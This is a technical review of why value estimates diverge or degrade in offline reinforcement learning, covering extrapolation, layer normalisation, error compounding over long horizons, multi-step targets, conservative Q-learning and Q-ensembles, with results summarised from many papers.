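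Yue and colleagues found that in diverging runs, the policy's actions were close to the maximum size and much larger than the logged ones. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern in critics trained only on logged next actions. On Hopper's medium log, the average size of the logged actions was 62% of the maximum, while the actions the critic rated highest averaged 95%. On a maze log, the figures were 81% and 99%. Since unlogged actions never entered these critics' targets, extrapolation alone can make a critic rate actions near the limit highest. Self-excitation begins when the learner uses the values of those actions in its training targets.

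### Layer normalisation

If distant inputs cause the trouble, one remedy is to limit their effect inside the network. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each hidden layer, separately for every input, so that they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. An extreme action then can't produce extreme signals in the later layers. Yue and colleagues show that this keeps the kernel between a training point and a distant one below a constant, however far apart they are. In the two-dimensional illustration, the kernel with layer normalisation peaks at the training point and fades with distance.

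This makes a positive eigenvalue less likely but does not rule one out, and Yue and colleagues call their argument intuitive rather than rigorous. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for networks that combine layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights. The proof covers off-policy data and needs no target network, but learning may still converge to wrong values. Their analysis also shows that a nonlinear network can be unstable even with on-policy data, because the curvature of its output is a separate source of instability. Rawat's statement that any two parts of the triad are safe together therefore does not always hold. In both groups' tests, layer normalisation stopped the divergence in Baird's example.

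Other standard techniques did less well than layer normalisation. When Yue and colleagues trained TD3 on a Walker2d log without a separate target network, weight decay and dropout did not prevent divergence. Batch normalisation, which computes its statistics across a batch of inputs, made the value estimates oscillate. Weight normalisation helped, but on two large mazes it scored well below layer normalisation.

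The most striking improvement was in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. Yue and colleagues started with Diff-QL, which combines a TD3-style critic, a diffusion model as the policy, and a cloning term. Its last ten checkpoints averaged 29.6 across six mazes. Its best checkpoints averaged 75.4, so training had reached good policies and then lost them. Layer normalisation raised the average over the last ten checkpoints to 73.1. The headline score of 80.8 also depends on sampling successful attempts more often when training the policy.

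A stronger cloning term could not replace layer normalisation. In one large maze, a weak term gave a decent score at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. A term 20 times as strong kept the values stable, but the policy copied poor behaviour and never left the maze. Layer normalisation kept the values stable with the weak term.

Yue and colleagues also removed random transitions from nine locomotion logs, covering three bodies and three levels of data quality. This breaks the coherence that BCQ's guarantee needs, because the next state in one record often no longer starts another, so training cannot correct its value directly. With 10% of the data left, all the tested algorithms did much worse, and layer normalisation greatly improved them. With 1% left, it raised the total score over the nine tasks from about 50 to 300 for CQL, which penalises high values for unlogged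 actions, and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC. A total of 300 is about 33 per task, while the best methods average above 90 on the full logs. Layer normalisation made little difference on the full logs, presumably because their records already constrained most values.

### What the eigenvalue test leaves out

The theory omits target networks, which most practical algorithms use. The target network is usually a slowly moving average of the current one, so each update changes the target only slightly. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, prove that under mild conditions, a target network with a well-chosen update frequency can guarantee convergence, even for nonlinear networks and off-policy data. In Yue and colleagues' tests on reduced logs, adding a moving-average target improved DDPG, and layer normalisation improved it further. A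 positive eigenvalue therefore shows that the simplified algorithm will diverge, but an algorithm with a target network may still be stable.

The predictions also assume that training reaches a steady state, in which the chosen actions stop changing and the kernel keeps the same proportions. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their D4RL locomotion and maze tasks but could not explain it. Standard kernel theory assumes an infinitely wide network, which keeps the kernel constant. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the usual assumptions of kernel analysis do not fit ordinary reinforcement learning, where new data can shift the distribution. Yue and colleagues limit their theory to offline training because a fixed log avoids this particular problem.

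In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theories ignored Adam's momentum, which makes each update depend on past errors as well as the current one. They derive an exact stability condition that includes momentum. For small enough learning rates, however, training is stable if all eigenvalues of a matrix much like A have negative real parts, and the derivation still assumes a steady state. Their optimiser, AdamO, pushes the rows or columns of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular. Using it only for the critic raised TD3+BC's average score from 29.6 to 66.1 on locomotion logs of 10,000 samples.

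### Features that become too similar

A competing explanation places the damage in the network's last hidden layer. The Q-value is a weighted sum of this layer's outputs, which are called features. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent directions the features use. Each singular value gives the strength of one direction, and their measure, the effective rank, is the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total. In offline training on Atari games, networks with 512 features ended up using only 20 to 100 directions, and scores generally fell along with the rank. Even a large network cannot distinguish many situations with so few directions.

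Using a dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse, nor, on a small grid problem, did restarting the network for each round of fitting. Training on observed returns, without bootstrapping, prevented it. A penalty that evened out the singular values improved offline DQN in all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%, and CQL in 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the penalty as treating a symptom.

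In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) then measured the dot product φ · φ′, where φ is the feature vector of a logged state-action pair and φ′ that of the next pair. During Q-learning on two Atari games, the product kept rising even though the average Q-values had settled. It stayed low when the targets used the logged next action but rose when they used an action sampled from a model of the behaviour policy, so even plausible actions can cause the problem if the critic never trains on them directly. They proposed that, with bootstrapped targets, random noise in gradient descent favours solutions in which consecutive pairs have similar features.

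A result about linear learning connects the two accounts. Training with fixed features fails to converge if the sum of φ · φ′ over the log is at least 1/γ times the sum of φ · φ. For a single record with φ = 1 and φ′ = c, this condition becomes γc ≥ 1, which is almost the same as the condition for self-excitation. The accounts differ on why the next pair responds so strongly. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the network's extrapolation, and object that the rival theory assumes a TD error near zero, which is rare in practice. They also tried the DR3 penalty, which keeps φ · φ′ small, on Diff-QL and found no substantial benefit.

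Self-excitation explains runaway values, but offline agents can get worse even without them. When Kumar and colleagues started DQN and CQL from a good network, performance fell immediately while the training loss stayed small. Adding the DR3 penalty to CQL raised its score after three million training steps from 16 to 71 in a medium-sized maze and from 0 to 28 in a large one. These results support the view that similar features are harmful, whatever produces them.

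The evidence for effective rank as a warning sign is weaker. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that higher rank was associated with better scores when they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm with small training batches. Across a wider range of models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Changing the activation function or adding an auxiliary training task could raise the rank without improving the score. They also found that bootstrapping alone did not explain the collapse in rank.

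### Penalising impossible actions

Layer normalisation stops values from exploding, but it doesn't ensure that actions at the edge of the allowed range have lower values than logged ones. In the test on Hopper's medium log, the highest-rated actions averaged 94% of the maximum size with layer normalisation and 95% without it. A stable critic can therefore still give its highest value to an action that isn't in the log.

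*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* addresses this with PARS, an algorithm that adds two changes to TD3+BC with layer normalisation. One multiplies all rewards by a constant, which makes small differences between actions into larger differences in value. Layer normalisation prevents the network from fitting these larger differences just by enlarging its internal signals, so it has to distinguish actions more finely. In a toy regression, scaling the outputs by 100 weakened the kernel between a point at the boundary of the data and points outside it, and predictions outside the data became lower relative to those inside. Scaling didn't help without layer normalisation.

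PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions that the robot cannot perform. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, it samples commands 100 or 1,000 times larger. Penalising these makes the values slope downwards beyond the data without directly lowering the value of any usable action. The distance matters because penalising actions just outside the permitted range lowered performance.

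PARS averaged 81.6 over eight mazes, while the best of ten earlier methods averaged 60.6. PARS also used four critics and a search over about ten settings, although a single setting did well in the mazes. In IQL, which never needs the values of unlogged actions during training, reward scaling with layer normalisation helped in all three mazes tested, but the penalty added almost nothing. PARS's results may depend on details of the setup. When Qiao and colleagues ran it on mazes of the same eight types, it averaged 70.6, and in the two large ones it scored about 49 instead of 84.

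## Errors that build up over long tasks even with broad data

The failures described so far begin with actions missing from the log, but even a broad log may not prevent failure over a long task. Errors in value estimates for late steps pass back to earlier steps through the Bellman targets, and they can add up or even multiply along the way.

### A log that covers every feature but reveals almost nothing

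In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved that errors can multiply under conditions that look ideal. Their tasks last H steps (the horizon), and the learner knows d features of each state and action. The Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, with separate weights for each step, a property called realisability. The logged data are spread as evenly over the features as is mathematically possible. The learner only has to estimate the value of a given policy, not find a good one.

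Even so, every algorithm has some task of this kind on which it needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples for a useful estimate, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With 8 features, that is about a million samples for 10 steps and a trillion for 20.

The proof constructs such a task with two actions. Let m = d/2. Each step has m ordinary states and one special state, here called the hub.

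- In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub, and the second leads to the ordinary state with the same number at the next step. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub.
- Each combination of an ordinary state and an action has a feature of its own. The hub's features are a blend of the m features that belong to the first action, each with weight 1/√m.
- Ordinary states pay nothing until the last step, when they pay +1 or −1 at random, with mean r₀. Hubs pay fixed amounts that make a hub worth exactly √m times as much as the first action in an ordinary state at the same step, as its features require.
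- The log contains every ordinary state and action equally often, but no action taken in a hub.

The task starts in a hub, whose value is 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = m^(−H/2), because in the second case the value grows by a factor of √m with each step back from the end. In the log, the two versions differ only in the random rewards at the last step. With m = 4 and H = 10, r₀ is 1/1,024, so the reward is +1 in 50.05% of cases instead of 50%. Detecting this bias takes on the order of mᴴ records, whatever the algorithm. A learner that could act would need only one episode, because its total reward would be either 0 or 1.

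One-step supervised learning (H = 1) avoids this problem. Ordinary least squares estimates the weights from n samples with a squared error of order d/n. Because the log covers every feature, those weights also give good predictions for inputs missing from the log, including the hub. The labels are observed rewards, so their noise can be magnified only once. In a longer task, the labels for earlier steps contain predictions about later ones.

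Suppose the learner's estimate for the next step's hub is wrong by ε. The first action leads to that hub from every ordinary state, so the estimates for all m ordinary states have the same error ε. The current hub's estimate is the sum of these m estimates, each multiplied by 1/√m, so its error is √m · ε. With m = 4, the error doubles at every step. Wang and colleagues call this geometric error amplification. Even at a factor of 1.5 per step, an error grows about 3,300-fold over 20 steps, whereas adding 20 equal errors gives only 20 times one of them. In the error recursion for Q-learning given earlier, this amplification would appear as new errors δ that grow from round to round.

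The result also applies to finding a good policy. A learner that must first choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard task has to determine whether the hard task is worth 0 or 1. A second construction, with random transitions and rewards only at the last step, shows that errors in estimating transitions can multiply in the same way.

This log is arguably not broad, since it covers the features but not the states. It has no records of actions in the hubs, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite for a policy that starts in a hub. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result, that no algorithm can guarantee efficient learning even when the coefficient is bounded for all policies and the learner can represent all their Q-functions. They also show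 that the gap between online and offline learning can be arbitrarily large with a fixed number of features.

### Assumptions that restore efficient learning

Efficient here means that the number of samples grows at most polynomially with the horizon and the other relevant quantities. One assumption that achieves this is mild distribution shift. The shift at each step can be measured by comparing how heavily the policy's next states and actions use each direction in feature space with how heavily the log represents it, and taking the largest ratio of the first to the second. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error by an expression that contains the product of these ratios over all steps. Keeping that product small is a strict requirement, because even if every ratio is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 13,800.

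Bellman completeness is the assumption that if the learner can represent a function, it can also represent the exact Bellman target computed from that function. The hard task violates this assumption. A hub's exact target is a fixed reward plus the next hub's estimate, so an error of ε in that estimate should cause an error of ε in the target. The features cannot represent such a target, and the error grows to √m · ε. With completeness, the regression can match the target everywhere, so the largest error does not grow.

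Unlike realisability, completeness can become harder to satisfy as the function class grows. A larger network is more likely to represent the true Q-function, but it must also represent the Bellman target of every function it adds. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a guarantee that doesn't need completeness and requires only weak coverage from the logged data, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*.

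PRO-RL learns a value function together with a visit ratio for each state-action pair, which is the share of time a good policy spends on that pair divided by the pair's share of the log. It looks for the ratios that give the highest reward when used to reweight the log, with a penalty that keeps them from varying too much. The value function keeps the reweighted visits consistent, so that a policy cannot leave a state more often than it enters it. The method is efficient if the log covers one good policy and the learner can represent that policy's visit ratios and a suitably penalised version of its value function.

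This is consistent with the impossibility results, which make no assumptions about visit ratios. In Foster and colleagues' construction, any class containing the right ratios would have to be so large that its size alone would explain the number of samples needed.

The main guarantee fails without the penalty. Suppose two opening actions have equal value under perfect play, but one leads to a state the log doesn't cover. Without the penalty, the algorithm may pick that action even with infinite data, and then have to guess in a state where a wrong choice gives no reward.

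Zhan and colleagues compare the assumptions behind several methods. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly regresses on Bellman targets, and deep Q-learning with a slowly changing target network is its neural counterpart. BVFT selects among candidate Q-functions by comparing them in pairs.

| Method | What the log must cover | What the learner must be able to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | all policies | the Bellman target of every function in its class |
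| BVFT | more than all policies | the best policy's Q-function |
| A typical pessimistic method | one good policy | the Bellman targets of every function, for every candidate policy |
| PRO-RL | one good policy | that policy's value function and visit ratios |

### Extra data that make the estimates worse

A worst-case construction might not reflect how real networks behave, since their features often transfer well to new tasks. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested this on six simulated control tasks. They trained an agent online, kept its final policy as the target, and used the last hidden layer of its value network as features. The network had just learned the target policy's values, so these features could represent them well. They then used a linear method to estimate those values from logged data.

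The log always contained a million transitions from the target policy, to which Wang and colleagues added transitions from a random policy. A second linear method, least-squares temporal difference learning, had the following typical errors, on tasks where the average true value was between 320 and 340:

| Task | No random data | 0.5 million added | 1 million added | 2 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
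| Hopper | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

Adding data from weaker trained policies could be much worse. With fitted Q-iteration, the error sometimes grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The error in the target policy's estimated value was smaller than the gap in value between the target policy and the weaker one in only five of 24 comparisons, and it exceeded 1,000 in nine. The methods also had an advantage in these tests, because Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by checking it against the true values.

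For discounted tasks, the theory guarantees stable estimates if the ratio C is below 1/γ². With γ = 0.99 this limit is about 1.02, so the guarantee applies only when the logged data is very close to what the target policy would produce.

No step in this experiment selects actions for their high estimates, so Q-learning's overestimation loop does not occur. Unlogged actions still enter the targets, though, because the log may lack the target policy's actions in states that only the random policy reached. The experiment therefore shows that good features and plenty of relevant data are not enough, but it does not separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of missing actions. Wang and colleagues also note that reweighting whole trajectories would have worked here, because at least 30% of the data came from the target policy.

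### A billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether enough data would let standard offline algorithms solve hard tasks. They generated logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for four OGBench tasks. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes to given positions. Two others are button puzzles on 4 × 5 and 4 × 6 grids, where pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the fourth, a simulated humanoid must cross a giant maze.

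The experiments excluded as many other difficulties as possible. The agents received exact positions instead of images, and the evaluation left out goals that might require generalising beyond the log. The logs came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places. On easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or a 4 × 4 puzzle, the algorithms generally improved with more data from the same scripts, which suggests that the logs covered the necessary behaviour.

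On the hard versions, more data soon stopped helping. Behaviour cloning, IQL, contrastive reinforcement learning and SAC+BC, which adds a cloning term to soft actor-critic, all scored 0% on the eight-cube task at every dataset size. On the 4 × 5 puzzle, IQL succeeded 20% of the time with 10 million transitions and 19% with a billion. That average came from one of the five goals, which IQL reached almost every time, while it never reached the other four.

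Park and colleagues then tried nine changes to SAC+BC with the largest logs, including Transformers, ten Q-networks instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training. They also enlarged the network to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size. Some changes helped in the maze or on individual tasks, but none helped consistently. They could not rule out that an even larger network with a lower learning rate would succeed, but the largest one they tried took eight days to train.

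### The combination lock

Park and colleagues tested whether the horizon was responsible by building a combination lock task in which they knew every true value. The lock has H states in a row. In each state, the correct one of two actions moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, so the value of a state under perfect play is minus the number of steps left. The states have scrambled binary codes, so the network has to memorise the correct action for each one.

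The log contains both actions equally often in every state. Pessimism is unnecessary because there are no unlogged actions to overrate, so Park and colleagues used plain Double DQN.

They compared the usual one-step target with an n-step target, which adds up n logged rewards before it uses an estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′).

With n = 64, information from the end of a 4,096-state lock reaches the start through 64 estimates instead of 4,096. This version's log consisted of 64-step segments in which the actions were either all correct or all wrong, so each learner trained on a log that suited it.

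As H grew from 256 to 4,096, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much less accurate, with larger errors in states further from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

A small TD error can therefore hide a large value error. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show this with a simple identity. Let eₜ be the gap between the estimate at step t and its one-step target, computed with the current network. Without discounting, and with a known value at the end, the error in the estimate at step t is exactly

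eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and every estimate is 0.1 above its target. The mean squared TD error is 0.01, but the first state's value is 100 too high. If each estimate is instead randomly 0.1 above or below its target, the errors partly cancel, and the first state's value is typically off by about 3.2, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of the number of steps.

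The lock's errors add up, whereas those in Wang, Foster and Kakade's task multiply. The lock's errors are also avoidable in principle, since a table trained to exact convergence would have no gaps to accumulate. A neural network whose training stops with small gaps everywhere does accumulate them. A discount factor below 1 caps the total, as in the earlier error recursion.

### Longer targets on the hard tasks

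On the large robotics logs, Park and colleagues changed SAC+BC's targets to 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. They also introduced SHARSA, which shortens the policy's horizon as well. In SHARSA, a cloned high-level policy proposes 32 intermediate goals, a value function trained on multi-step targets picks the best, and a cloned low-level policy tries to reach it. The success rates, in per cent, were:

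| Task and method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 puzzle, SAC+BC | 17 | 19 | 19 | 16 |
| 4 × 5 puzzle, 25-step SAC+BC | 0 | 40 | 71 | 71 |
| 4 × 5 puzzle, SHARSA | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle, SAC+BC | 9 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle, 25-step SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| 4 × 6 puzzle, SHARSA | 0 | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| Eight cubes, SAC+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
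| Eight cubes, 50-step SAC+BC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight cubes, SHARSA | 0 | 16 | 36 | 21 |

Results on the puzzles and the giant maze both fit the explanation that errors accumulate. On the puzzles, changing only the targets made a large difference once the dataset was big enough. In the maze, with a billion transitions and a million training steps, SAC+BC succeeded 5% of the time with one-step targets and 82% with 50-step targets. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns values without bootstrapping, reached 62%.

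The results on the cubes need another explanation, because longer targets alone achieved nothing there, while cloning with intermediate goals, which uses no value estimates, succeeded 27% of the time with the largest log. Park and colleagues argue that the best action for a distant goal can depend on the whole layout of the task, which makes the policy itself hard to learn even from perfect values. An intermediate goal gives the low-level policy a simpler problem. SHARSA still did not master all four tasks, and on the cubes its score fell when the log grew from 100 million to a billion transitions.

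### The price of following the log

An n-step target uses the next n logged actions, including bad ones. Suppose an agent in a lock with 1,000 states receives a reward of −1 per step and is 100 steps from the end, so the correct value is −100. The log records two correct actions and then a wrong one, which sends the agent back to the start. The three-step target is about −1,003 because it includes the 1,000 steps needed to reach the end again. A one-step target would use only the first logged action and then the value of acting well from the next state.

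Xu and colleagues combine both sources of error in an approximate formula. Let L be the mean squared TD error for n-step targets, and let A be the average loss from taking a logged action instead of the policy's own. The squared error in the starting value is then roughly

(H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A².

The first term shrinks as n grows, because fewer estimates lie between the start and the end. The second grows, because the targets span more logged actions. If the policy is nearly optimal, the losses from these actions all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. With H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, one-step targets give a typical error of 3.2. With 50-step targets, the error falls to about 1.1 if logged actions lose 0.001 on average, but rises to about 9.8 if they lose 0.01. The formula assumes that the TD errors are random and only weakly related to each other, so it describes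 only a tendency.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step methods assume the logged behaviour is nearly optimal over short segments. Their large logs came from scripts that did short tasks competently, so they fit this assumption better than logs of poor or erratic behaviour would.

### Predicting distant states under the learned policy

Training can avoid relying on the logged actions by predicting which states the learned policy would reach. But a model that predicts one step at a time has to run repeatedly on its own output, so its errors compound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* describes a model that takes a state, an action and a number n, and directly generates a state the policy might reach n steps later. The critic's target can then use the reward and value of a distant state without relying on the logged sequence of actions.

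The model learns by bootstrapping. For a logged transition from s to s′, its prediction for n + 1 steps after s is trained to match its own prediction for n steps after s′, where the current policy chooses the action at s′. Errors can therefore still enter when the policy chooses actions that aren't in the logs. To limit these errors, training starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them up to a cap. In 30% of cases, it also uses the logged next action instead of the policy's.

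The experiments compared this model with other ways of training the critic, on 50 standard OGBench tasks, 25 with noisy or exploratory data and 25 with long horizons. All five methods trained the policy in the same way. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Critic targets | Standard | Noisy | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| Multi-step, following the log | 52 | 23 | 13 |
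| Multi-step, one-step model run repeatedly | 45 | 32 | 5 |
| Geometric horizon model | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| Universal horizon model | 55 | 39 | 22 |

The geometric horizon model, an earlier method, also jumps directly to future states but has no way to set how far ahead. Using several steps of logged actions to compute targets helped considerably on the standard tasks, but on the noisy tasks it gave no benefit on average over one-step targets. This is consistent with poor logged actions biasing the targets.

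The new model's advantage also depends on how accurately it predicts the future. In the giant humanoid maze, it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 46% for targets that followed the logged trajectories. Prediction is difficult there because the body has many joints and the maze is large, whereas the logged trajectories actually happened.

### Choosing which logged actions to follow

Xu and colleagues' Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) keeps the logged trajectories but tests at each step whether the value target should continue along them. It draws N actions from a model of the behaviour policy and compares their estimated values with that of the logged action. If the logged action's value at least matches the highest of these, the target continues through the logged action; otherwise it stops and uses the critic's estimate.

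In symbols, let V(s) be the critic's value for acting with the learned policy in s, and let c be 1 if the logged action passes the comparison and 0 if it fails. Working backwards through a segment of the log, HQL computes

Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁ · [Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

The first two terms are the ordinary one-step target. The bracketed term applies only if the next logged action passed, and it corrects the critic's current estimate of that action using the later part of the segment.

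Xu and colleagues tested this on combination locks with 512 to 4,096 states, randomly replacing some of the correct actions in the logged segments with wrong ones. With clean segments, the one-step learner's error was a thousand times larger on the longest locks than on the shortest, while HQL and the 64-step learner avoided this growth. Replacing one action in 500 made the 64-step learner's values diverge, even though 88% of the segments remained clean. With corrupted segments, HQL had a lower error than both other methods at every length.

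On six groups of OGBench tasks, HQL's average success rate after offline training was 40%. Long-horizon Q-Learning, which penalises one-step estimates that conflict with longer logged returns, reached 34%, and Q-chunking, which treats eight actions as a single decision, reached 21%. The paper's main result, 74% against 49% for 8-step targets, was measured after a further million steps of online training. In the giant ant maze, HQL rose from 1% to 87% during online training, so most of its success there depended on that phase.

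HQL rarely uses long targets. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, 77% of HQL's targets covered a single step and only 6% covered three or more, although it allowed up to 16. An otherwise identical method that always followed the log had the lowest average success rate of the methods compared, so HQL's gain came from choosing when to follow it. But that choice relies on the critic's own ranking, so if the critic overrates a bad logged action, the target will extend past that action instead of stopping there.

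## Conservative Q-learning and other ways to distrust unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's value estimates for unlogged actions, so the policy avoids them without a separate constraint. BCQ and BEAR instead leave the estimates as they are and restrict the actions a policy may choose. They also need a model of the behaviour policy, which CQL does not. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) implements CQL by adding about 20 lines of code to soft actor-critic.

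### The CQL loss

CQL trains the critic to minimise

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

All the states come from the log. The last term is the usual squared TD error, where y is the Bellman target. E_μ averages over actions drawn from μ(a|s), which is close to the learned policy, so the first term lowers the values of actions that the policy favours. E_β averages over the logged actions. This term has a minus sign, so training raises their values, which keeps the penalty from lowering every estimate. α controls the strength of the E_μ and E_β terms.

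If the values are in a table, each entry can move freely and the result has a simple form. Let β(a|s) be the share of the records in state s that show action a. The part of the loss that involves Q(s, a) is then α(μ − β)Q + ½β(Q − y)². Setting its derivative to zero gives α(μ − β) + β(Q − y) = 0, and therefore

Q(s, a) = y − α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

An action that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did loses value, and an action that it takes less often gains some. Here is the result for two actions with α = 1:

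| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned policy's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bellman target | 10 | 12 |
| CQL's estimate | 10.9 | 4 |

The agent now prefers the first action. If the target of 12 was an extrapolation error, CQL has kept the agent from taking a bad action. If the target was correct, the agent loses 2 by taking the first action. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on how often each policy takes an action.

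This calculation holds the learned policy fixed. If the policy went back to copying the log, both ratios would be 1, the penalty would disappear and the second action would look better again. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy under CQL's values is the one that maximises its return according to the log, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. In this example, a policy that takes the second action with probability p scores

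10 + 2p − α · ((1 − p)²/0.9 + p²/0.1 − 1).

The best p is 1 when α = 0.1 and 0.19 when α = 1. As α grows further, the best p falls towards the behaviour policy's rate of 0.1. α therefore determines whether the agent mostly imitates the log or acts on its own estimates.

In the most common version of CQL, μ is the set of action probabilities that maximizes the penalty plus a bonus for spreading probability across actions. The first average plus this bonus then equals log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the action with the highest current estimate. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 12, μ puts 88% of its weight on the second.

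### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL does not overestimate the learned policy's value in any logged state if α is large enough. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, not to each action. In the example, the first action's estimate of 10.9 is above its target of 10, but the policy's average is 4.7, well below the 11.8 computed from the targets. Without the term that raises the values of logged actions, each action's estimate is a lower bound, but the bound is looser.

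The proofs need several assumptions:

- α has to outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. More data therefore allow a smaller α.
- Every action has some probability in the logged behaviour in each logged state. If an action never appears, the formula divides by zero and its table entry would fall without limit.
- When the policy is learning too, it has to change slowly. For this reason, the practical algorithm trains the actor with a lower learning rate than the critic.

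Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions and to some networks that behave like kernel methods, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

Another theorem shows that, with high probability, the learned policy's true return is at least the behaviour policy's return plus the improvement estimated from the log, minus a bound on sampling error. This guarantees an improvement only when the estimated improvement exceeds that bound. Part of the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

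In experiments with neural networks on three Hopper logs, CQL's predictions were between 7 and 43 below the returns its policies earned. Without the term that raises the values of logged actions, CQL's predictions were between 23 and 157 too low. BEAR's predictions were between 4 and about 1,400 too high. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 Q-networks gave predictions that were thousands or hundreds of thousands too high.

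### How CQL did in 2020 and afterwards

CQL's early results were strongest on logs that mixed several policies. On a Hopper log with random and expert data, it scored 110.5, while no other method passed 12. It scored 61.2 and 53.7 in the two medium-sized ant mazes, where the best earlier score was 8. In the large mazes it scored about 15, while every other method scored 0. On logs from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods. With 1% of an online agent's Atari data, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, 36 times the next method's score. With 10% of the data, it scored higher than the other methods on three of five games.

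Other researchers struggled to reproduce some of these scores. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) reports that the published code scored 27.1 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, compared with 62.4 in the original paper. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) could not reproduce the maze results despite extensive tuning. Some comparisons, however, were biased against CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reports that two papers compared their own scores on a newer version of the logs with CQL's scores on an older version, which generally gives lower scores.

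### Ensembles that take a low estimate

CQL penalises a rare action even if the network's estimate of its value is well supported. In principle, an ensemble of Q-networks that start from different random weights can separate well-supported estimates from poorly supported ones. Training brings the networks' estimates together where the log has plenty of data, and the estimates tend to spread out elsewhere, so their spread can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

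Soft actor-critic uses the lower of two networks' value estimates. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) increased the number of networks to N and used the lowest estimate. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of two is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3 below. Suppose 500 networks rate the second action in the earlier example at 12 on average. If the standard deviation of their estimates is 3, the lowest is about 3 and the agent avoids the action. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the lowest is about 11.4 and the agent takes the action, however rare it is in the log.

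This method, SAC-N, sometimes needs a very large ensemble. On Hopper's medium log it took 500 networks to learn stably, which explains why 20 were not enough in Kumar and colleagues' test. An and colleagues traced the problem to networks whose value estimates slope in the same direction around the logged actions. If all the networks predict that pushing a joint harder is better, their estimates stay close together even for harder pushes that are not in the log, so the penalty there is small. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, penalises similar slopes and needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks.

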